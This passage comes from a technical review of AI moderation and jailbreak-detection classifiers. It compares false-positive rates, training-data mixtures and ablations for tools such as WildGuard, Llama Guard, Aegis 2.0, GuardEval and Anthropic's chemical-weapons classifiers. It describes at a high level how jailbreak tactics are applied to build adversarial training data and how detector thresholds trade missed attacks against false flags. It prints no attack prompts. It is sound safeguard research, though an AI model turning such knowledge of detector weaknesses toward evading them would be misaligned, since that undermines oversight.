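| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The production data raised every score by more than the synthetic data had, even though there was less of it. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to explain the larger gains.

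The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, so it gives a rough idea of how false positives could change. At a precision of 8.6%, the classifier flags 10.6 harmless texts for every harmful one it catches. At 62.1%, it flags 0.6. If the self-harm classifier's precision improved by this much at a given recall, it would catch the same number of harmful texts with about one-seventeenth as many false positives. The actual change depends on the threshold, which OpenAI does not report for this test.

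Unlabelled production text helped mainly when the classifier had no labelled production data. The team used 100,000 unlabelled production texts to train some models with an added penalty, which applied whenever a second network could distinguish public text from production text. This penalty pushes the classifier to ignore features that merely identify the source. With only public labels, the penalty raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the model had labelled production data, the penalty raised that score only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the score for hate fell from 0.843 to 0.818.

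Markov and colleagues also warn that academic datasets are useful for the first version of a classifier but can make it worse once it has enough well-labelled production data. These datasets use different definitions of harm and have misleading features of their own, such as the hash signs in hateful tweets. The warning is plausible, but the table can't show how large the effect is because all three mixtures contain the public data.

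### ToxicChat, a public test from 2023

OpenAI did not release its production data. Lin and colleagues made a public alternative, ToxicChat, from user prompts to the online demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. They sampled the prompts between 30 March and 12 April 2023. ToxicChat has 10,166 items, each the first message of a conversation, and more than 99% are in English.

Four of the researchers did the labelling. In a trial on 720 prompts, they agreed 96% of the time. To save work, they then used Jigsaw's Perspective service to score a first batch of 7,599 prompts and accepted the 4,668 with very low scores as harmless. In the trial, this shortcut would have missed one of 48 toxic prompts. People labelled the rest of the batch and another 2,756 prompts. In the finished dataset, 7.1% of items are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts.

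The researchers tested four existing tools, then trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets. They report precision and recall. The last column below is the false positive rate (FPR), estimated from those two figures and the 7.1% share of toxic items.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.02% |
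| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 88% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 0.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 1.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% | 18% |
| RoBERTa trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 8.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% | 2.4% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 2.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 1.7% |

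The estimates assume the test included the prompts Perspective had cleared. The paper describes scoring only the human-labelled prompts, but about an eighth of those are toxic, so HateBERT's precision could not have fallen to 6.3% on them.

Three of the four existing tools rarely flagged harmless prompts but missed most toxic ones. The fourth, HateBERT, was built for abusive language on social media and flagged almost everything. Using a classifier outside the setting it was built for can therefore lead to missed toxic prompts or to false positives.

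The models trained on ToxicChat and RealToxicityPrompts are the most useful to compare for false positives because their recall is nearly the same. The ToxicChat model made about a fifth as many false positives, and this ratio holds whatever the share of toxic items. Some of the improvement comes from matching the annotators' idea of toxicity, since the same annotators labelled both its training data and the test. Among the older datasets, ConvAbuse, which contains abuse directed at earlier conversational systems, gave the best balance of precision and recall. This suggests that the type of text matters as well as the labels.

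### How newer classifiers score on ToxicChat

ToxicChat is a sample of two weeks of prompts to a chatbot that few people still use, but developers still test on it. WildGuard, an open classifier from 2024, has an F1 of 0.71 on it, according to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026). The small RoBERTa model that Lin and colleagues trained on half of ToxicChat scored 0.72.

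Many newer models do worse. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.51 for version 3 of Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard, 0.30 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 0.26 for Llama Guard 4 12B. The first Llama Guard scored 0.62 in the comparison by Rao and colleagues, though with a different test setup. These low scores probably reflect misses more than false positives. On one of the other test sets in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 2% of harmless items and missed 43% of harmful ones.

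Weak models are not the only reason for the low scores. A small guard in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) had an F1 of 0.85 on HarmBench, a set of prompts written to be harmful, but 0.49 on ToxicChat. Adding synthetic paraphrases to its training data had a limited effect on the ToxicChat score. ToxicChat's labels may explain part of the gap, since *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) argues that a classifier was right to flag several prompts that ToxicChat labels harmless.

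### Removing the real prompts

An ablation by Rao and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of real prompts. About 2% of WildGuard's training examples were real user prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. When the team removed these 1,888 examples and retrained, F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. On WildGuard's own test of synthetic prompts, it fell from 88.9 to 88.7. Average F1 over five public prompt tests fell by 2.2 points, and ToxicChat accounted for nearly all of that loss.

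The amount of data hardly changed, so the loss must come from what was in those prompts. A developer who tested only on synthetic prompts would have concluded that the real ones were useless. But F1 doesn't show whether the retrained model flagged more harmless prompts or missed more toxic ones. The labels on the real prompts came from OpenAI's moderation service, which misses most of ToxicChat's toxic items. A model trained on them may have learned mainly from the harmless half, in which case the real prompts would have reduced false positives. Publishing precision and recall for both versions would settle the question.

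### Setting the threshold on the wrong prompts

Real prompts also matter when developers choose a threshold, where their effect on false positives is easy to measure. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors, most of which use a language model's internal activations or gradients. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, then applied it to real prompts.

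One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, the false positive rate (FPR) was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model. Because the threshold was set with only 200 Dolly prompts, chance alone could raise the FPR to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. MTK's FPR was lower when its threshold was set with ToxicChat samples of the same size. Excluding WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

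The researchers trace part of the problem to MTK's reference data. MTK compares each prompt with stored examples of harmless and malicious text, and some of the harmless examples come from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore get lower scores than real prompts, which makes the threshold too low. A classifier trained on curated harmless prompts could have the same weakness, because it would learn to recognise that style of writing as safe.

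Correcting the threshold reduces false positives but also misses more attacks. With Llama 2 as the language model, MTK detected 96.5% of attacks on average at the Dolly threshold, but flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on separate ToxicChat prompts, the false positive rate fell to 5.4% and the detection rate to 57.0%. Unlike a new threshold, better training data could in principle reduce both false positives and missed attacks.

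*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar shift for a detector that scores whole conversations. The researchers tested it on about 1,000 real conversations, after removing any with known unsafe keywords. It flagged 11.6% with its threshold set on one version of a synthetic benchmark and 20.0% with its threshold set on another. A variant trained to ignore the surface features of particular attack types flagged none, so the change in training removed these false positives without any real conversations in the training set.

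### Using real traffic to find mistakes

Developers can also learn from real traffic without training on it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its guard model. Live traffic and staff reports reveal a type of prompt that the guard handles badly. Staff collect at least 30 examples, and language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts of the same type.

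Role-play was one such type. The guard deployed in March 2026 caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. Real user prompts revealed this problem to Sangfor. After Sangfor retrained the guard with synthetic text, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. The test prompts came mostly from production traffic, so the improvement is not limited to the synthetic style.

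### How often detectors flag real chats

ShareChat gives an idea of how rarely detectors flag ordinary conversations. Yan and colleagues ran two detectors, the open toxicity classifier Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service.

| | Detoxify | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot messages | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Conversations with a flagged user message | 9.7% | 6.8% |

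These rates count all flagged messages, not just false positives. Detoxify flagged more of the users' messages, but OpenAI's service flagged twice as many of the chatbots' messages. Neither is stricter on both kinds of message, so changing one threshold would not make them agree. Detoxify also covers fewer languages, and its rates leave out about a quarter of the data.

Zhao and colleagues checked WildChat messages that only one of these two detectors had flagged and found that most were toxic. Most of these disagreements were therefore misses by the other detector rather than false positives.

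The rates also depend on the product. Detoxify flagged 2.8% of user messages to Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, and 5.2% of those to Grok. WildChat's rates are higher, especially in its later release. Its publishers removed 1.54 million conversations counted as toxic, about a third of the original collection, which left 3.20 million. ShareChat's rates, by contrast, are probably too low, because people tend to share conversations that they don't mind others reading.

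### The limits of real data

The first obstacle is privacy, because prompts can contain names, medical details and company secrets. OpenAI says it obtained consent from the customers whose data it used and let them opt out. Anthropic drew its harmless prompts from contractors instead of production traffic. Opt-outs can skew the sample if customers with sensitive but harmless uses, such as clinics, are more likely to choose them.

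Private training data also makes the results hard to check. According to *TRACE*, Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million in-house examples, and Llama Guard 4's training data is also in-house. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many real prompts these models learned from.

Real data also contain few examples of the rarest harms. Even after several rounds of active learning, OpenAI had too few for some subcategories, so it had a language model write more and sent those to annotators. If the harmless prompts in a training set are real and the harmful ones are mostly synthetic, the classifier could learn to tell real text from synthetic text instead of harmless from harmful.

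Finally, prompts from one product's users don't represent those from another's well. In ShareChat, 63.3% of requests to Perplexity seek information, compared with 34.2% of those to ChatGPT, while Claude has the largest share of technical requests. A training set of search queries would contain few examples of role-play or code. Only about 5% of OpenAI's training examples were in a language other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the model on other languages.

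Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Persona Guardrail* that, at Uber, a classifier fine-tuned on examples from particular AI agents did well on those agents but worse on new ones, or when an agent's permitted tasks changed. They instead chose a general language model that reads a written description of each agent's tasks. For each new agent, the model first runs on production traffic without blocking anything, and the team updates the description to include legitimate requests it had left out.

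## What do open training datasets contain, and which parts matter?

Developers without production traffic can train a classifier on published datasets. WildGuard's training set, which Rao and colleagues released in 2024, is a useful example because its example counts are public and developers still use it in newer training mixtures. The team also retrained the classifier with each part removed in turn and found that each part mattered most on tests that resemble it. None of these experiments measured false positives separately.

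### What WildGuard learned from

WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items. WildGuard classifies answers as well as prompts, so 17,821 of the synthetic prompts appear twice, once with an answer that complies and once with a refusal. Another 3,501 items train it to recognise confusing answers, such as those that help but begin with a warning. Without the repeats and these extra items, about 65,000 prompts remain.

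| Source | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, direct | 16,513 | 6,017 |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 15,778 | 15,750 |
| Human-written datasets | 2,130 | 7,361 |
| Real user prompts | 944 | 944 |
| Total | 35,365 | 30,072 |

"Direct" means the request is not disguised. To get harmful direct prompts, Rao and colleagues divided harm into 13 kinds, listed specific topics under each and asked GPT-4 for realistic requests on every topic. To make the adversarial prompts, they collected jailbreak tactics from real chats and applied two to seven of them to each direct prompt, whether harmful or harmless.

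GPT-4 wrote the harmless direct prompts, which are of two kinds. Some only look unsafe. These follow the ten groups of XSTest and include "How do I build a bridge in business relationships with my clients?" and a request for Captain Ahab's social security number. Others deal safely with sensitive subjects, such as a question about whether one may write a sequel to a favourite book for a class, which touches on copyright without asking for a violation. Rao and colleagues don't report how many prompts are of each kind.

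Both kinds are hard negatives, and so are many of the 15,750 disguised harmless prompts. Ordinary requests come mainly from the human-written part, where 6,000 of the 7,361 harmless prompts come from conversations Anthropic collected to train a helpful assistant. The 944 harmless real prompts include a question about a configuration file in PyTorch, a programming library. Together, these two groups make up about a tenth of all distinct prompts, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's production traffic was harmless.

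The share of harmless prompts also varies by source. It is 46% overall, but only 27% among the direct synthetic prompts. A classifier that could recognise GPT-4's way of writing a short, plain question could therefore treat that style as weak evidence of harm. The human-written prompts offset the imbalance in numbers, but they may not remove this association because their style is different.

### Removing one part at a time

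The table shows F1 for prompts, in percent, after the team removed each source and retrained.

| Test | Full set | No adversarial | No direct synthetic | No real prompts | No human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 70.8 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 72.1 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 71.1 |
| Aegis test | 89.4 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 79.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
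| HarmBench | 98.9 | 86.7 | 79.3 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| WildGuard's test, adversarial | 85.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| WildGuard's test, direct | 91.7 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 88.5 |

The team reports a single score for each version, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if it repeated the training. Another experiment gives a rough idea. When the researchers trained six different base models on the full set, scores ranged from 70.8 to 73.8 on ToxicChat and from 94.7 to 99.8 on HarmBench. Changes of one or two points may therefore mean little.

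Removing the adversarial data lowered the score on WildGuard's own adversarial prompts by 8.4 points and on HarmBench by 12.2, but raised the score on OpenAI's moderation test by 3.2.

Removing the direct synthetic data lowered the HarmBench score by 19.6 points, but it raised the ToxicChat score by 4.5 and even slightly raised the score on WildGuard's own direct prompts. Copyright requests may partly explain the HarmBench drop. Rao and colleagues included HarmBench's copyright requests in their test, and the direct data has 1,507 training items on copyright violations, compared with 264 in the adversarial data. A classifier trained without the direct data may not have learned to count such requests as harmful.

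The real prompts mattered mainly on ToxicChat, as the previous section described. The human-written prompts mattered most on the Aegis test, where removing them lowered the score by 10 points. That test consists of prompts from the same Anthropic collection, and a third of WildGuard's human-written prompts come from the matching training set. Removing the human-written prompts also lowered the score on direct prompts in WildGuard's own test by 3.2 points.

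Rao and colleagues conclude that every source is essential for high performance across tasks, but the table supports this only in part. Removing the direct synthetic data raised F1 over WildGuard's whole prompt test from 88.9 to 89.8. The evidence for including that data is stronger on other tasks, such as recognising refusals, where WildGuard's F1 fell from 88.6 to 84.9 without it.

Removing the human-written part lowered the average F1 on four tests of harmful answers from 82.4 to 76.4, the largest drop for any part, even though it contains no answers. Removing the adversarial data lowered the average to 78.6, while removing either the direct synthetic or the real prompts changed it by about one point or less. On answers to XSTest questions, removing the human-written prompts lowered F1 from 94.7 to 81.8. The classifier seems to learn something about harm from prompts that it also uses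 on answers.

### Does any row measure false positives?

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier can't produce false positives on them, and its F1 depends only on recall. The HarmBench F1 scores correspond to a recall of 98% when the classifier is trained on the full set, 77% without the adversarial data, and 66% without the direct synthetic data.

The other tests contain both harmful and harmless prompts, and a lower F1 can come from either error. The ToxicChat test has 362 harmful and 2,491 harmless prompts. Suppose the full model caught 80% of the harmful ones. Its F1 of 70.8 would then mean about 167 false positives, or an FPR of 6.7%. The F1 of 60.5 without real prompts could have arisen in very different ways:

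| Possible result without real prompts | Recall | False positives | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only false positives increase | 80% | 306 | 12.3% |
| Only misses increase | 63% | 167 | 6.7% |

The same uncertainty affects the ablation's most interesting result. F1 rose on all three public tests with harmless prompts when the team removed the direct synthetic data, nearly three-quarters of which is harmful. Fewer false positives would explain the rise, and the lower recall on HarmBench would fit a classifier that had become less strict overall. But recall on SimpleSafetyTests stayed at 99%, which suggests the losses on HarmBench were limited to certain topics. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that a large share of harmful direct prompts causes over-flagging.

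### WildGuard as a filter

Rao and colleagues measured false positives most clearly in a different test. They used several classifiers to screen the prompts and answers of Tulu 2, an open chat model, and replaced the answer with a refusal whenever a classifier flagged either one. They used 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, all written in the disguised style of a jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
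|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |

WildGuard let through the fewest harmful requests and also caused the fewest refusals of harmless ones, so greater strictness can't explain its lead. Its 0.4% refusal rate is one request out of 250. With Llama 3 as the chat model, WildGuard raised the refusal rate from 7.6% to 8.0%, also an increase of one request.

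With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 2.2%. The prompts also favour WildGuard, because they come from a dataset built with the same method of disguising requests as its own training data, which included 15,750 disguised harmless examples. The low rate shows that WildGuard can tell disguised harmless requests from disguised harmful ones when the disguises are familiar, but the test doesn't measure how it treats ordinary requests. Because the team tested only the complete model this way, the result can't be attributed to any particular part of the training data.

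### Llama Guard, a smaller mixture

*Llama Guard* (2023) introduces Meta's first classifier of this type and describes the classifier's training set as "low in volume". The set has about 13,000 items, according to Rao and colleagues. Meta started with prompts that people had written for Anthropic to provoke harmful answers, added prompts from its own testers, and produced the answers and labels in-house.

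The first Llama Guard is based on Llama 2 7B. Rao and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on WildGuard's data, so we can compare two classifiers that share a base model.

| Test (F1, in percent) | Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B with WildGuard's data |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 61.6 | 73.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| HarmBench | 67.2 | 94.7 |
| WildGuard's test | 56.0 | 89.5 |

These gaps must come from the training, because the base model can't account for them. The larger training set is probably part of the reason, but WildGuard's test also uses the same definition of harm as its training data. On HarmBench, Llama Guard caught about half of the harmful prompts and the other model caught about 90%. Llama Guard did better on OpenAI's test, so more data of one kind does not improve results on every test.

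For Llama Guard 2, Meta added difficult examples to the original training set by changing existing prompts so that their correct label flipped. Pairing each changed prompt with its original follows the same principle as OpenAI's sentences about groups and objects. Meta also switched to a newer base model, so the effect of the pairs alone is unknown.

### Aegis 2.0 and its topic-following data

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set that Nvidia researchers built for companies to use in commercial products. About half of its 34,248 items are single prompts, and the rest are prompts with answers. The prompts come from Anthropic's conversations, a collection of jailbreaks and two sets of test questions for chatbots. The researchers used Mistral 7B, an older open model, to write most of the answers because it often complied with harmful requests.

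At least three people labelled each of 29,048 items. By majority vote, 35% were safe, 52% were unsafe and 13% were "Needs Caution", a label for ambiguous cases. The team counted these as safe in training, which raised the safe share to 48%.

The annotators judged each conversation as a whole, and the team gave its prompt the same label. So a harmless prompt could be labeled harmful if it led Mistral to write something harmful. Ghosh and colleagues accept this because they think a prompt that draws out a harmful answer should count as unsafe. But the rule is risky when measuring a false positive rate on prompts, because another chat model might answer the same prompt harmlessly.

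Unlike WildGuard's set, Aegis 2.0 has no large group of harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The team suggests generating some in future to keep the model from being overly defensive. The team also added 5,200 refusals, written by another language model, so that the classifier would train on harmful requests followed by harmless answers. Adding them raised F1 on answers to XSTest questions from 0.847 to 0.883 but lowered F1 on WildGuard's answers from 0.771 to 0.757.

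The most unusual part is a set of 1,080 dialogues for training chatbots to stay on topic. Each dialogue comes with instructions, such as to help a customer close a bank account. A question about trends in digital payments then counts as a violation even though it is safe, so the classifier can't label it correctly without the instructions.

This could reduce false positives by teaching the classifier to apply the policy it has been given, or increase them because the model learns to reject many harmless questions. The team compared classifiers trained with and without these dialogues. The last four tests cover categories missing from the safety policy used in training.

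| Test (F1) | Safety data only | With topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation test, prompts | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| WildGuard's test, prompts | 0.821 | 0.816 |
| WildGuard's test, answers | 0.757 | 0.775 |
| XSTest, answers | 0.883 | 0.862 |
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Explicit image requests | 0.699 | 0.772 |

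The blend helped with all four new categories but had mixed effects on the older tests. Some of the change may come from the policy's format, because the blended model appears to have received a full description of each category, while the model in the middle column received only a list of names. A safety-only model with full descriptions averaged 0.812 on the four older tests, almost the same as the blended model's 0.816.

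The new categories give better evidence for the blend, because their test prompts include harmless requests, such as general questions about investing, as well as violations. But the gains are again measured in F1, so a developer who wants fewer false positives can't tell from them whether the topic-following data would help.

### GuardEval, a mixture of mixtures

*A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 existing datasets into one called GuardEval, which has 131,708 prompts and about 41,000 answers. Of the prompts, 16,225 come from WildGuard and 16,921 from Aegis 2.0. Almost 30,000 (23%) come from two hate speech research datasets, and 17,481 come from a dataset about social norms. Much of the prompt data therefore wasn't written as requests to a chatbot.

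The researchers limited how many examples each source could contribute, so that large sources wouldn't dominate, and tried to balance the labels within each source. They don't report what share of the final dataset is harmless.

Combining datasets also means combining their definitions of harm. By default, the team labelled a text unsafe if any source did. For conflicting or ambiguous cases, they also checked the text with OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, and kept it only if two of the three judgements agreed. Some odd labels remain, such as a request for a detailed plan to reconstruct the Taj Mahal, which is labelled unsafe probably because it comes from a dataset about when chatbots should decline requests, including harmless ones.

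Machlovi and colleagues trained a classifier called GGuard on this mixture and, unusually, published its false positive rate. On GuardEval's own test, GGuard flagged 21.4% of harmless items: 31.5% of prompts but only 5.2% of answers. It missed 14.2% of harmful prompts and 53.8% of harmful answers. A higher threshold cut the false positive rate to 8.3%, but GGuard then missed 35.2% of harmful prompts.

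Many of the test items are difficult, and some of the "harmless" ones may be mislabelled, so the false positive rate should be lower on everyday traffic. But some of the errors are clear. For example, GGuard flagged a request for a Python script that uploads images with comments in the style of Donald Trump, giving "illegal activity" as the category. Llama Guard, Nvidia's classifier and OpenAI's service did not flag it.

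The FPR also varied by identity group. Compared with text about nonbinary people, the rate was 45 to 49 percentage points higher for text about Black or Muslim people, and 36 to 38 points higher for text about Middle Eastern or LGBTQ+ people. The hate speech collections are a plausible cause, given what Dixon and colleagues found on Wikipedia. Machlovi and colleagues argue that more diverse data would reduce over-blocking, but they never added or removed a source, so their experiments can't confirm either explanation.

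They did test the mixture as a whole, by training four open models on it. Most scores improved. For example, Gemma's F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.78 to 0.86. But the F1 of Microsoft's Phi-4 on WildGuard prompts fell from 0.86 to 0.71, so training on even a very large mixture can make a capable model worse on a test drawn from one of the mixture's sources.

### The mixtures compared

| Mixture | Main sources | Size | Harmless share | Source of labels |
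|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Anthropic's red-team prompts, Meta's own prompts and answers | About 13,000 items | Data not public | Meta |
| WildGuard (2024) | GPT-4, older human-written sets, a few real prompts | 86,759 items | 46% of distinct prompts | Mostly GPT-4 |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | Anthropic's conversations, jailbreaks, test questions | 34,248 items | 48% of human-labelled items, including ambiguous ones | People; language models for many answers |
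| GuardEval (2026) | 13 older datasets | 131,708 prompts, about 41,000 answers | Not reported | Inherited from the sources |

The mixtures are less independent than they look in the table. All four draw on prompts that Anthropic collected for its early research on chatbots, either directly or through another dataset. GuardEval gets them through at least three datasets: WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails (a set of labelled answers). If the people who wrote prompts for Anthropic rarely asked about some harmless subject, all four mixtures may have the same gap, even though Machlovi and colleagues found very few near-duplicates between GuardEval's sources.

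Information about where labels came from can also be lost when one dataset reuses another. Machlovi and colleagues list WildGuard's labels as human. But WildGuard has fewer than 2,000 prompts with human labels, all in its test set, and GuardEval took more than 16,000 prompts from WildGuard, so most of the labels it took must have come from GPT-4. When Rao and colleagues checked 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with people on the harmfulness of 92% of the prompts. Despite this good agreement, a classifier trained on these labels can still learn GPT-4's false positives.

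The datasets differ more in topic than in source. Ghosh and colleagues found that Aegis 2.0 has more on racism, immigration, politics and relationships, while WildGuard's data has more on the environment, finance, education and particular companies. WildGuard's data also has little on suicide or the sexual abuse of children. A developer who expects many conversations about mental health has reason to add both harmful and harmless examples on that subject.

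### What companies leave undisclosed

Of the 11 tools that Rao and colleagues compared in 2024, only three had public training data: WildGuard, the first Aegis Guard and BeaverDam, which classifies answers. Meta has not released the training data for its Llama Guard models, and Google has not released ShieldGemma's. OpenAI published a test set of 1,680 examples but not its training data.

Licences are one reason companies may build their own datasets. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuard's training data, which restricts the dataset's use in commercial products. Aegis 2.0 avoids this restriction by using only models whose licences allow commercial use.

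With an open dataset, anyone can count how often "kill" appears in harmless prompts, or remove a group of examples and retrain. WildGuard's public data includes thousands of prompts modelled on XSTest and similar harmless questions, so a low FPR on XSTest would partly result from training on prompts like those in the test. A closed model might do well for the same reason, but only its developer could check.

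## Can training data be generated from written rules?

Developers can also give a language model a constitution and have it write examples of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic did this for chemical weapons, and the resulting classifiers stopped most jailbreaks while blocking few ordinary conversations. However, their false positives were far more common in difficult chemistry. OpenAI found that generated data can also make a classifier worse.

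### From rules to examples

Sharma and colleagues wrote one list of harmful content and one of harmless content. The harmful list covers making, obtaining and using the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and getting around the controls on them. Anthropic's announcement of the work gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not.

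The harmless list has three parts:

- Harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, soap, batteries and high-school lab work.
- Harmful requests outside chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam or counterfeit money. They count as harmless here because this classifier's only job is to stop chemical weapons.
- Harmless requests outside chemistry, such as gardening advice or making a sandwich.

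Some entries in the last group, including "Increasing concentration when working", "Purification of natural gas" and "Developing release systems for a computer program", reuse words from the harmful rules in innocent senses. They therefore produce hard negatives much like the questions in XSTest.

The team turned the lists into training data in five steps:

1. A model trained to answer every request, however harmful, wrote prompts for all the categories.
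2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each prompt.
3. Another model removed accidental refusals. A refusal stored as a "harmful answer" would teach the classifier to flag harmless text.
4. The team varied the examples by translating and rewording them, changing the instructions that precede a conversation, and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
5. It added the pool of harmless prompts and answers from contractors.

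The team left out attacks from its automated red-teaming system because the "harmless" examples that came with them were too close to the harmful rules and added noise.

More generated data and more kinds of variation generally improved the classifiers. The finished system also increased refusals on Claude.ai less than each of three alternatives that used a larger Claude model with written instructions instead of a trained classifier. One of the three included 32 training examples in its instructions.

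One rule in the policy probably causes some unwanted blocks by design. The input classifier's instructions require it to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher or a new language, regardless of the message's content. A novelist practising an invented language with Claude could trigger this rule, and adding harmless examples to the training data wouldn't change that.

### Why a loss of robustness says something about false positives

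The team measured its training experiments by robustness, the share of jailbreak attempts that a classifier catches while its false positives stay within a fixed limit. For a limit α, such as 0.5%, the calculation has two steps:

1. Find the lowest threshold at which the classifier flags no more than a share α of the harmless prompts.
2. Count the share of jailbreak attempts that score above this threshold.

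The first step uses only harmless prompts. If a change in the training data makes harmless prompts score higher, the threshold has to rise, and jailbreaks that used to score just above it get through. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with harmless rules | 0.6 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Trained without them, same threshold | 0.6 | 4% | 90% |
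| Trained without them, threshold raised to meet the limit | 0.9 | 0.5% | 50% |

The last two rows describe the same classifier at different thresholds. At the old threshold, it produces eight times as many false positives. At the new one, false positives are back to normal, but missed jailbreaks become the problem. A paper that holds the FPR constant will report only the second result.

Robustness can also fall because jailbreaks score lower while the scores of harmless prompts don't change. Removing harmless training data should mostly raise the scores of harmless text, so false positives are the likelier explanation in the experiment below. But the number of false positives can't be calculated from the result without the scores, which the paper doesn't give.

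### Removing the harmless rules

Sharma and colleagues trained a version of the classifiers without the data generated from the harmless rules, but kept the contractors' pool of harmless text. Including the rule-based data improved robustness by more than 40%. This general pool was therefore a poor substitute for harmless examples chosen with the policy in mind.

There are at least three possible reasons why the rules help. They may supply the right topics, such as ordinary questions about chemicals. They may supply more data, which also improves robustness. Or they may stop the classifier from treating a synthetic writing style as a sign of harm, which it could learn to do without the rules because people wrote all the other harmless prompts. This would cause false positives on the synthetic prompts of OR-Bench, which the team used to set its thresholds.

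Another experiment helps separate these explanations. The team removed the three parts of the harmless list one at a time, and each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single part mattered most for both the input and output classifiers. Since every version still included generated harmless text, writing style can't easily explain all of the loss. Having less data still could, because the team, unlike Dixon and colleagues in their Wikipedia experiment, didn't replace the removed examples with an equal number of others.

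Including requests for phishing scams in the training data helps a chemical-weapons classifier learn to distinguish chemical weapons from other criminal topics. Without them, nearly everything sinister in the data concerns chemical weapons, so the classifier could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

An earlier prototype gives weaker evidence for the same point. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Classifiers built for this wider subject with the improved method had an FPR of about 1.74%. The improved method included many more harmless rules, but also new thresholds, more training data and more variation. The prototype's thresholds were deliberately set to favour catching attacks, so missing harmless rules were not the only cause of the 44% refusal rate.

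The team also used a repair loop, in which it looked for kinds of harmless request that a classifier often refused, added them to the harmless list and retrained the classifier. This reduced false positives in preliminary experiments, though the paper gives no figures.

### The model underneath

A classifier also inherits something from the model it starts from. Sharma and colleagues trained the same classifiers, with the same data and settings, from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku:

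- a base model, which had only learned to predict text
- a version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a version with further training to be helpful even when that means being harmful

Input and output classifiers were both most robust when built from the base model. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches a model a definition of harm that conflicts with the written rules. For example, the model may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while these rules cover only chemical weapons. The new training data would have to correct this before the classifier could apply the narrower policy.

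This explanation fits the safety-trained version better than the one trained to help with anything. The latter should be less likely to label harmless text as harmful, but it also did worse than the base model. Perhaps any training for conversation makes a model harder to adapt. Either way, two developers could use identical data and get different false positives because their starting models differ.

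### Where the false positives are

The paper reports four measurements of how often the finished classifiers blocked harmless or apparently harmless text. MMLU and GPQA are sets of exam questions. MMLU's chemistry questions are at school and college level, while GPQA's are hard even for people with advanced training.

| Text | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
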